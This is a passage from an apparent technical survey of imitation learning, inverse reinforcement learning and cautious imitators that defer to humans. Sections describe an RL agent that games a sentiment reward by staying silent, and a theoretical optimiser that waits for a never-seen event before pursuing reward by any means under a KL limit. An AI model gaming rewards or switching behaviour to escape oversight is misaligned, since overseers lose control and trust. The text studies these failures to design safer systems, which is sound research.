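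The designer therefore has to assume something about the demonstrator's rationality, and the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong it can be before the inference fails. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that fits the behaviour under its assumed model. They then ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

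| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator always acts optimally | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| The demonstrator values some randomness as well as reward (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

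The table assumes the designer has correctly described how actions affect the world and how much the demonstrator discounts the future. If either is wrong, none of the three models guarantees even the best policies. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

These standards are demanding. A reward function fails the stronger one if it ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order, even though the mistake might lose almost no reward. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor or the description of the world to have small effects, but leave the proof to later work. The evidence on how well the models fit people is mixed. Brown and Niekum cite studies in which the Boltzmann formula predicted human actions well, while Skalse and Abate cite observable differences between human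 data and data generated from the standard models.

The theorems concern which reward function a learner ends up with, not whether its probabilities are calibrated while it learns. The one error that the Boltzmann model is fully robust to can still badly distort those probabilities.

### Eleven choices

Suppose a person has either goal A or goal B, with equal prior probabilities. The record contains eleven choices, each between an option that suits A and one that suits B. For either goal, the option that suits it is worth 1 more than the other. The person chose A's option six times and B's five times.

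Each choice of A's option multiplies the odds of goal A by $e^\beta$, and each choice of B's option divides them by the same amount. Five choices on each side cancel, which leaves

$$P(A\mid D)=\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

If the person's true $\beta$ is 1, the posterior for A is 0.73 when the designer assumes 1 and 0.993 when the designer assumes 5. A is the more likely goal in both systems, as it would be with any positive $\beta$, so a test that checked only which goal came first would find no difference between them.

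But when people with $\beta=1$ split their choices six to five, the goal favored by only five choices is the true one 27% of the time. The second system gives that goal a probability of only 0.7%. Over all possible records of eleven choices, the system's preferred goal would be wrong in about 5% of cases, while its probabilities would imply an error rate of about 0.1%.

The error matters when the system has to decide whether to ask. In the restaurant example, if asking a question counts as a loss of 1, a wrong booking is a loss of 10, so a system should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. The first system asks, but the second goes ahead because it calculates an expected loss of 0.07, when the true value is 2.7. In the off-switch game, the second system would bypass anyone whose expected error rate was above 0.7%, when the limit should have been 27%. Assuming too high a $\beta$ therefore weakens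 the incentive to defer that assistance games rely on.

The second system's posterior does not reveal this, because Bayes' rule only compares the goals with each other. A designer can get a warning by also checking how probable the record is under the assumed model. If the demonstrator has goal A, the probability that exactly six of the eleven choices favour A is about one in ten when $\beta$ is 1, but only about six in a billion when $\beta$ is 5.

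Setting $\beta$ correctly is difficult because behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value between options. A demonstrator who is twice as reliable as another but cares half as much will act the same way. Brown and Niekum address this by fixing the overall size of the reward weights. A designer could also estimate $\beta$ from the choices of people whose goals are known, if those people are about as reliable as the demonstrator.

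The likelihood formula can cause overconfidence even when $\beta$ is right, because it treats every choice as independent evidence. Suppose an assistant decides once to use a summary template and then uses it for ten documents. With $\beta=1$ and a value difference of 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a preference for summaries by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when the single decision justified a factor of only $e$, or about 2.7.

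Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid using $\beta$. They set a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, and keep every reward function consistent with all the limits. More demonstrators can only shrink this set. The true reward function is guaranteed to stay in the set only if no limit is too strict, so the designer still has to know how good the demonstrators are. The set also contains no probabilities, so a system can't use it to work out whether it is 73% or 99% sure.

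### Wanting and knowing

A woman walks past an open café to another one, which is closed. She might want coffee from the second café and not know that it is closed, or she might know and just want a stroll. Her walk is consistent with both explanations, but telling her that the café is closed would help her only in the first case.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to want coffee from the café or a stroll. If she wants coffee, she takes this route 90% of the time when she thinks the café is open and 5% of the time when she knows it is closed. If she wants a stroll, she takes it 30% of the time. A system that knows the café is closed, and assumes she knows too, gives coffee a probability of $0.05/(0.05+0.30)$, or 14%. If the system allows a 50% chance that she thinks the café is open, the probability that she takes this route if she wants coffee becomes 47.5%, and the posterior for coffee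 rises to $0.475/(0.475+0.30)$, or 61%.

Economists have worked on this problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust explain that rewards, beliefs and discounting together contain many more unknowns than behaviour can determine. The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and note that IRL methods that avoid modelling the environment make it implicitly. Under this assumption, the person who walked to the closed café can't have been mistaken about its opening hours.

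Researchers can instead infer beliefs if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game and doesn't otherwise care where the ball lands. From the players' choices of serve, they inferred what the servers believed about their chances, and concluded that distorted beliefs made their play suboptimal. The method depends on tennis having an agreed objective, and an assistant rarely knows a colleague's goal so well.

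Other work infers beliefs and preferences jointly. Baker and colleagues model a person as planning with incomplete and possibly false beliefs, and calculate a joint posterior over beliefs and desires. Evans and colleagues also allow for false beliefs, and for people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. Under their model, somebody who plans to eat well but buys a cake at the counter might have a stable wish to eat well and a predictable weakness. An ordinary IRL system would have to treat the purchase as noise or a love of cake.

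Richer models of this kind can help. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. But each addition to the model gives the system another way to explain the same action. If the woman turns back as soon as she reads the sign on the door, that is good evidence that she didn't know. Without such evidence, the conclusion about her goal depends largely on the prior probability that she was mistaken.

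The demonstrator may also know things that the system doesn't. The economists' models allow for this by assuming that each person sees private factors that affect the value of each option and then always chooses the best one, so the choices look random only to the observer. Under the standard assumptions about these factors, the choice probabilities follow the same softmax formula that IRL researchers use for demonstrators who make mistakes. An IRL system that uses this formula can therefore allow for hidden information, provided its effect is like random noise drawn independently at each decision.

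The hidden information in the office, by contrast, persists from one task to the next. A colleague who wants a translation today probably wanted one last week, and the assistant's knowledge of this affects every piece of work for that colleague. A model that treats this information as independent noise will count differences between colleagues as unreliability in the assistant. To avoid that, the designer has to realise that colleagues differ and give each one a separate reward function. Gao's point that designers can't supply what they don't notice applies to such models too.

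IRL therefore moves the hidden-information problem into the model of the demonstrator. This is still an improvement over cloning when the designer has some idea of what is missing. A designer who knows that colleagues want different things, but not who wants what, can build that into the model and get a system that is 70% sure of a person's goal and asks. Cloning gives the designer no way to include that knowledge.

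## Guarantees for imitators that act only when sure and otherwise ask

Inferring a goal requires an account of how goals lead to actions, and a wrong account can produce false confidence. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, presents an imitator that considers many policies the demonstrator might be following instead of inferring a goal. It acts on its own only to the extent that the plausible policies agree. Otherwise it asks, which here means letting the demonstrator choose and take the action, not asking them what they want.

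### How disagreement becomes a question

The designer supplies a list of policies, possibly an infinite one, and gives each a prior weight $w_0(\pi)$. The imitator updates these weights as it goes:

$$w_t(\pi)\ \propto\ w_0(\pi)\prod_{k\in D_t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$$

Here $w_t(\pi)$ is the weight at step $t$, $D_t$ is the set of earlier steps at which the demonstrator chose the action, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $h_k$ is everything that happened before that step. The product omits the imitator's own actions, so they never count as evidence about the demonstrator.

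The imitator then ranks the policies by posterior weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more policies and makes the imitator more cautious. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the kept set $\Pi^\alpha$ gives it:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h_t)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_t)$$

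If the kept policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The imitator hands over to the demonstrator with the leftover probability, $\theta$.

Suppose an assistant follows one of two policies, which the imitator considers equally likely at the start, and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Translate | 10% | 80% | 10% |
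| Hand over to the assistant | – | – | 70% |

If the assistant follows policy A, 10% of documents should be translated. With the imitator in charge, 17% are translated, because the imitator translates 10% itself and a tenth of the 70% it hands over are also translated. As long as the imitator keeps the true policy among its candidates, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, which is 1.7 times here.

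Each summary the assistant chooses multiplies the odds of policy A by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After two summaries, policy B has a weight of 4.7%, so the imitator drops it, copies policy A exactly and never asks again. But an assistant who follows policy B would start with two summaries 4% of the time, and the imitator would then copy the wrong policy permanently.

### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, with some prior weight $w$ above zero. The probability that the imitator ever drops it is then at most $\alpha/w$. In the example, this limit is 10%, and the true figure is about 4%. The imitator also asks less and less, because the expected sum of the cubes of $\theta$ is finite even over an infinite time:

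$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. If the imitator keeps the true policy throughout, its own choices converge on the demonstrator's. Earlier theory required an environment that restarts after each attempt, and these results don't.

The limits are very loose. In the example, the right-hand side is 960,000, while the actual sum is between 1 and 2, because the imitator usually settles on a policy after two or three questions. The designer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and Cohen and colleagues write that they have no general guidance on estimating it.

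Two further theorems concern the consequences of the imitator's actions. They also assume what the paper calls fairness, meaning that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on who made the earlier choices. Then an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, neither will an imitator that keeps the true policy.

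The general limit is very weak for events that are merely rare. Over 100 documents in the two-policy example, it falls below 100% only for events that the assistant would cause with a probability of less than about $10^{-923}$. The real risk is much smaller than the theorem's limit, because the imitator usually settles on a policy within about four documents, and each of those raises an event's probability by a factor of at most 1.7.

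### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who finds restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes with a fixed probability of one-third, two-thirds or one for each combination of client and feature. There are 12 combinations, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits once the recommendations are 100 times more probable under some other set of probabilities than under the one the client wants. A client therefore quits immediately if the agent leaves out a feature that the client always insists on.

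With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps involve a client request, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of the requests it received. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the theorem does little to explain the good result.

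The posterior after 1,000 steps in one run shows why the imitator is cautious. The most probable policy gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 22%, and other kept policies gave it between 11% and 44%. The imitator therefore chose that combination only 11% of the time, the lowest of these values.

This example suits the method unusually well because the imitator sees which client is asking and the clients want variety. Any recommendations with the right frequencies satisfy them, so the imitator only needs to make calibrated predictions to serve them well.

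### Goals that the history leaves out

The office is different because each colleague wants a particular thing. 70% of colleagues want a summary, and only the assistant knows which ones. Suppose goals vary independently from one document to the next. The imitator's list contains three equally weighted policies, which summarise 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and otherwise translate.

At first, the imitator summarises with probability 0.6, translates with probability 0.2 and hands over to the assistant with probability 0.2. The assistant is always right, so the office serves the right goal with probability $0.6\times0.7+0.2\times0.3+0.2$, or 68%. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the imitator needs roughly 320 answers to rule out the two wrong policies. It then summarises 70% of documents at random, never asks, and is right 58% of the time. The service gets worse as the imitator learns, because the answers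 show it how often the assistant takes each action but don't supply the missing information about each colleague.

The theorems about copying still hold here. The assistant's actual policy depends on the sender, but the proofs need only the probabilities of the assistant's choices given the shared history, and the 70% policy gives those probabilities. The true policy is therefore on the list, and the imitator almost certainly keeps it and rightly stops asking questions over time.

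The fairness assumption fails here. A summary satisfies every colleague who gets one when the assistant chooses it, but an identical summary satisfies only 70% when the imitator chooses it. This happens even if nobody checks who chose, because the assistant's choice follows the colleague's goal and the imitator's doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' motorway example is unfair in the same sense, since the same manoeuvres succeed when the drivers choose them and fail half the time when the clone does. Without fairness, the two theorems about consequences no longer apply, and the imitator often gives colleagues the wrong document even though the assistant never does.

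If each document takes several steps, the list of policies must also account for who took the earlier steps. An assistant who has started a summary will always continue it, but one who takes over a summary that the imitator started will abandon it in 30% of cases. If no policy on the list includes this difference, the list doesn't contain the true policy, and even the theorems about copying would no longer apply.

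The method does work when the private fact never changes. If all the documents come from one colleague, the plausible policies are "always summarise" and "always translate". Each gives zero probability to the other's action, so the imitator hands the first document to the demonstrator, whose action rules out one policy, and follows the other from then on.

A designer who realised that goals vary could apply the minimum rule to goals directly, keeping "wants a summary" and "wants a translation" as separate possibilities for each new document. The system would then always ask. But $\alpha$ does not reflect the burden of asking. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the system would also ask every time in the office where 95% of colleagues want a summary, even though asking does more harm than good there.

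### The number of questions

Even when every assumption holds, the imitator may need to ask too many questions. Cohen presented the method in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a way to limit the damage from models that predict well until a moment when a wrong prediction would be catastrophic. Paul Christiano replied with a case in which a thousand models are equally likely, only one is right, and on almost every decision a different wrong model is the only one that disagrees with the rest. Each question then eliminates a single model, so the imitator needs about a thousand questions. In general, the number of questions grows as one over the prior weight of the correct model, and that weight could be astronomically small for a model of a human being.

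Cohen agreed, and added that the bound in the paper is even worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and a single observation would eliminate a large share of them.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when there are two possible actions and the demonstrator is predictable. It assumes that dangerous models have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The system acts if the models predicting one action outweigh the rest by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions grows roughly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, that is about a hundred questions instead of 100,000. Christiano accepted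 this for predictable demonstrators, but doubted that $\varepsilon/\delta$ would be small enough in practice.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met before, instead of keeping a list of weighted policies. They prove that the number of questions and the total shortfall against the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the limit on the shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. For ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 530,000 before any constant factors. The approach also fails when goals are unrecorded,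 because two messages that both read "the usual, please" look like the same situation even if they ask for different things.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. A program picks one of several models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After $R$ rejections, it abstains. With policies A and B as the models and both $s$ and $R$ set to 1, the program summarises 20% of the time, translates 10% and abstains 70%, as the cautious imitator does. Its risk of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

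Even harmless language models may give high probability to very different texts, and the program would then abstain too often to be useful. It could also abstain too rarely. For example, models trained on the same incomplete office log would all give a summary a probability of 70%, so the program would have no reason to abstain.

### Optimisers tied to an imitator

Developers often train an imitator further to earn reward. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they may penalise or limit its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original imitator, called the base policy. If the limit is $b$ nats (units based on natural logarithms), the trained system can make a behaviour certain only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least $e^{-b}$.

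This protects people only if the base policy gives low probability to whatever the trusted demonstrators would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a good Bayesian imitator won't do this, because it has to allow for behaviour it hasn't ruled out. Suppose the demonstrators never press a certain button, but the imitator has seen limited data and gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%. An optimiser that also presses it 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrators.

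Their main theorem extends this to new situations for an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every possible program, with more weight on shorter ones. For each program that models the demonstrators, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as the first document of the year 2040, and then pursues the reward by any means. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the altered version has about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data cannot change that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. An optimiser can therefore wait for the event and then adopt the new behaviour permanently, with a divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

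More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the paper proves that this happens extraordinarily slowly. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy copies the demonstrators perfectly.

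No computer can run the ideal predictor, so the researchers tested parts of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent was allowed 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, so the agent received half the maximum reward for each silent exchange. It used most of the allowed divergence in its first few replies, after which staying silent added little more. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

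A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model gives a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from the people in the training data than from the model of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. The experiment supports the claim that optimisers exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test whether behaviour that seizes control of the reward would be simple enough to exploit this way.

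The paper's description of all leading language models of its time as tied to a base policy soon became out of date. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty when training models to reason at length, since such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty because it makes training more stable, but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. With these replacements, the penalty slows the model's change at each stage but doesn't limit its total distance from the original demonstrators.

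The proposed fix is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy. If it has not discarded the true policy, it gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A system within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. In the two-policy example, averaging A and B gives translation a probability of 45%, so always translating adds only 0.8 nats of divergence on the first document. The cautious imitator gives translation 10%, which raises the divergence to 2.3 nats, the correct value if the assistant follows policy A.

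Sensible behaviour also diverges more from the cautious imitator. A limit of 1 nat for that document rules out every policy that always acts, because the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.3 and even the closest such policy is 1.2 nats away. The system has to leave some choices to a person or refuse to act. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and add that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people. They also know of no practical way to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

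The repair restricts the system to what the assistant might do after the same message. That might well include writing a summary for somebody else, because the repair doesn't supply a goal that wasn't recorded.

### Spreading the doubt instead of withholding it

Uncertainty about the demonstrator can also justify trying more actions. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) want an imitator that later reinforcement learning can improve, which ordinary cloning can make impossible. Suppose an assistant translates 20% of a rare kind of document and summarizes the rest. If the log contains three such documents, there is a 51% chance that all three were summarized. A clone trained on that log would then never translate such documents, so it could never discover that translating sometimes works better.

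Adding random actions everywhere would solve this, but would also spoil the clone's behaviour in situations it knows well. The paper instead averages over the posterior for the demonstrator's behaviour. With a uniform prior, this gives

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the demonstrator faced situation $s$, $N(s,a)$ is how often they took action $a$ there, and $A$ is the number of available actions. After three summaries, translation gets a probability of 1/5. After 1,000 summaries, it gets about 1/1,000. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a little of this policy into the clone preserves the clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, while covering everything the demonstrator might do. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can cover those actions much better.

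For robots, whose movements vary continuously, they train an ensemble of models on resampled versions of the demonstrations. They then add noise to the demonstrated movements where the models disagree, and train the final policy on the result. The table shows success rates on 16 simulated household tasks before and after a procedure that samples several actions and picks the one with the highest value, as estimated from 2,000 practice runs.

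| Training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with the same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

On three simpler simulated tasks, the advantage over uniform noise was smaller, and in one comparison uniform noise did slightly better. A real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot went from 3 to 5 successes in 20 with ordinary cloning, and from 7 to 13 with posterior cloning. In a separate simulated test, the benefit came from having a wider choice of actions at the end, not from more varied practice.

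Cohen, Bengio and colleagues warn against this averaging because it gives some probability to actions the demonstrator may never take. The two papers differ over what an optimiser will do with those actions. A robot rewarded for picking up a bowl may find a better grip, and a failed attempt does little harm. But a powerful system with a flawed reward may find a catastrophic shortcut, so leaving doubtful actions to a person is safer.

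Posterior cloning could also help an imitator learn to ask, which an ordinary clone can't learn from retraining alone. If the designer lists asking as a third possible action, and the office log contains 700 summaries and 300 translations, the posterior policy asks once in 1,003 documents. If, as before, asking first satisfies 90% of colleagues and summarising satisfies 70%, questions would become more common than summaries after 27 rounds of retraining with unlimited data in each round. Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments tested only new movements and didn't include anyone the robots could ask.

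## Simulations in which the hidden truth is known

Wagenmaker and colleagues scored their robots by how often they finished a task. A success rate is weak evidence of whether a system's confidence was justified, because a lucky guess counts as much as a sound inference. In a small artificial world, researchers set the hidden variable themselves and can calculate what an observer with the system's information ought to believe at each step. They can then measure how far the system's beliefs are from those of that observer.

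### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues built a game around a padlock with 15 up-or-down switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the padlock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten positions in the code are the same in every game, and the other five vary between games. The researchers simulated games played by experts who knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of these games. Each record gave the starting positions, the switches the expert flipped, and a token marking success. A network can learn the ten fixed positions from such records, but not the five that vary.

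An expert flips one of those five switches only if it is in the wrong position, so every flip in the records is correct. A network that treats its own flips as correct too will predict without good reason that the padlock will open. Douglas and colleagues describe this error in a smaller game with three unknown switches. If all three start down and the player flips them one after another, the network predicts success with almost 100% probability after the third flip. By then the padlock has stayed shut through three of the eight possible settings, so five remain, and the true chance that the current one is right is one in five.

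The researchers measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities for the padlock opening and the correct ones. After training on the experts' games, the divergence was 1.386, the same as for a player who was certain of success when the true chance was one in four.

They then let the network play, recorded whether the padlock actually opened, and trained it further on these games, including the failures. The delusion measure fell to 0.177. In the smaller game, the network's prediction error settled at a higher level than it had on the experts' games. The error should be higher, because it is harder to predict when a player who doesn't know the code will succeed.

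Retraining improved the network's estimates of its chances much more than its play. The retrained network opened the padlock in 17.1% of games, compared with 16.3% before. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips the other five in turn tries six of the 32 possible settings, and so succeeds 19% of the time. Doing better requires going back and trying other settings. Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining makes this strategy available, but the success rate suggests that the network seldom used it.

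The experts' games were still useful. A network trained only on random play, for twice as many steps as the first training stage, opened the padlock in 0.05% of games.

### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, so Douglas and colleagues used it to test predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses a move as if its later moves will be as poor as those in its data. They trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, most of which contain many bad moves, and conditioned it on winning. Its opponent played at random. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it had moved first. The table shows averages over four repetitions, with a win scored as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

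| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Play improved, as the theory predicts, but the measured incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly above its starting value for the first player. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact probabilities and guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit. The figures here compare two sets of estimates from an imperfect network. Conditioning on winning did come to make less difference to the results, which the divergence alone would not have shown. When the network moved first, conditioning on winning raised its score by 0.14 initially and by 0.07 after two rounds.

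### Why some learners repeat themselves

A learner that counts its own actions as evidence fails only in some games. In the version of the five-lever slot machine in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, whether it fails depends on how often the expert pulls a wrong lever and how often the machine gives false feedback. In settings where the learner stuck with its first choice, it was right in only about one run in five even after 2,000 rounds, no better than chance.

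A small change in the accuracy of feedback can determine whether the learner abandons a wrong lever. Suppose the expert pulls the best lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Each time the learner pulls a wrong lever, counting that pull as evidence multiplies that lever's odds, relative to the best one, by 36. If the feedback is right 99% of the time, a negative signal divides those odds by 99, and the learner soon moves on. At 95%, it divides them by only 19, so each failure nearly doubles the odds of the wrong lever.

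A less reliable expert makes the learner safer because each pull counts for less. In the simulations, learners coped with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes.

The paper also reports experiments in which the hidden variable is a goal. A simulated two-legged robot has to run at a target speed, which changes from one trial to the next. The expert sees the target, while the imitator sees only whether the robot is running too fast or too slowly. The researchers trained imitators by behavioural cloning and by DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into. Some imitators saw only the current moment, and others also saw the last five steps.

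Cloned imitators did worse with the recent steps than without them, even though those steps show how the signal responded to the robot's speed and so should have helped. The same happened with a four-legged robot that learned its target speed only after 200 steps. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and on the two-legged robot the recent steps eventually made its predictions of the expert's movements more accurate.

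The difference comes from what the histories contain during training. In a recording of the expert, the last movement predicts the next one very well, so a clone learns to rely on it and then repeats whatever it did first. Under DAgger, the histories contain the imitator's own mistakes. Repeating the last movement is then often wrong, so the network has to learn from the speed signal.

### Exploring to find the hidden variable

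DAgger requires an expert to be available to label many new situations. Vuorio and colleagues designed a method that needs only recordings of the expert and an environment to practise in. First, the imitator explores, and a network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. The imitator doesn't know the hidden variable, so the network learns not to treat the imitator's choices as evidence of it. The researchers then run this network on the expert's recordings to estimate the hidden variable for each one. Finally, they train a policy to copy the expert's actions given the situation and this estimate. In use, the imitator alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it.

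They tested this on the slot machine from *Shaking the foundations*, with 100 pulls per game. They also trained an ordinary clone with a memory, which is the most direct test of whether neural networks acquire the delusion that Ortega and colleagues derived on paper. The clone's probabilities closely matched those from conditioning on past actions, both in the expert's games and in its own, where it did much worse than the expert. The new method converged on the probabilities from treating past actions as interventions.

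Vuorio and colleagues also varied the expert and the machine from completely reliable to purely random. The conditioning rule matched the expert only when the expert behaved more randomly than the machine. This supports their expectation that delusions are largest when experts are consistent and environments are noisy.

Three harder tasks involved a moon lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot that had to reach an unknown place. Ordinary clones did much worse than an imitator with access to the hidden variable. DAgger quickly approached that imitator's performance in all three tasks. The new method matched DAgger in the first two tasks and came close in the third. The four-legged robot received only noisy hints about the direction, so it could set off the wrong way before it had enough hints to identify the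 right one.

The researchers also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that trains an imitator until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Such methods can in theory cope with hidden variables, but this one beat ordinary cloning only on the moon lander, where it still did worse than the new method.

These experiments show that the delusion can be large, but not how often it would be. Vuorio and colleagues added randomness to the environments so that the expert's actions would be a better clue to the hidden variable than the environment's responses. They also generated as many fresh demonstrations as the training could use, and kept the hidden variable fixed throughout each run. In the speed task, the imitator received a hint about its goal at every step.

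### Experts who make mistakes

Practice with an expert's feedback can help even if the imitator sees everything the expert sees. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who knows what to do but sometimes slips. The recorded policy is

$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu$$

where $\pi^\star$ is what the expert would do without slips, $\eta$ is the probability of a slip at each step, and $\nu$ is the distribution of wrong actions. The imitator is supposed to do as well as $\pi^\star$, although it only ever sees $\pi^\star_\eta$.

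They prove that an imitator learning only from recordings may need a number of them proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $\eta$ is the slip rate and $H$ is the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, a single slip takes the expert off the right path for good, so the rest of the recording doesn't show how to continue along it. With a slip rate of 20%, about one recording in a thousand stays on the path for 31 steps, and about one in five billion stays on it for 100.

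An imitator that can practise avoids this problem. It gets to the thirtieth step by itself, asks the expert what to do there, and receives a correct answer 80% of the time. Over many rounds of practice, the errors average out. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows at most about as fast as the square of the task's length. If the expert always intends the same action in the same situation, and the slips are rare enough and spread over enough different actions, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the length, even if the imitator doesn't know the slip rate. By contrast, Foster and colleagues showed that when the expert never slips, recordings can be as good as interaction.

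The first experiment used small language models that add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and write out each step. With a faultless expert, most methods worked, and cloning from recordings learned fastest. The researchers then gave each of the expert's tokens a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one, and made every token after the first mistake random. Cloning learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Two versions of the researchers' own procedure reached perfect accuracy.

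Their procedure differs from standard distillation mainly in that the student, when practising, always writes its most probable token instead of sampling one. This probably matters because a student that imitates a noisy expert and samples its tokens will soon make a mistake, after which the expert's advice is useless in this experiment. Success here therefore required interaction, but interaction alone was not enough.

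The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with a billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. When the teacher sampled its tokens normally, it solved 60% of the problems, and every interactive method did substantially better than cloning. When the researchers made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none, the student still learned under only one version of their procedure.

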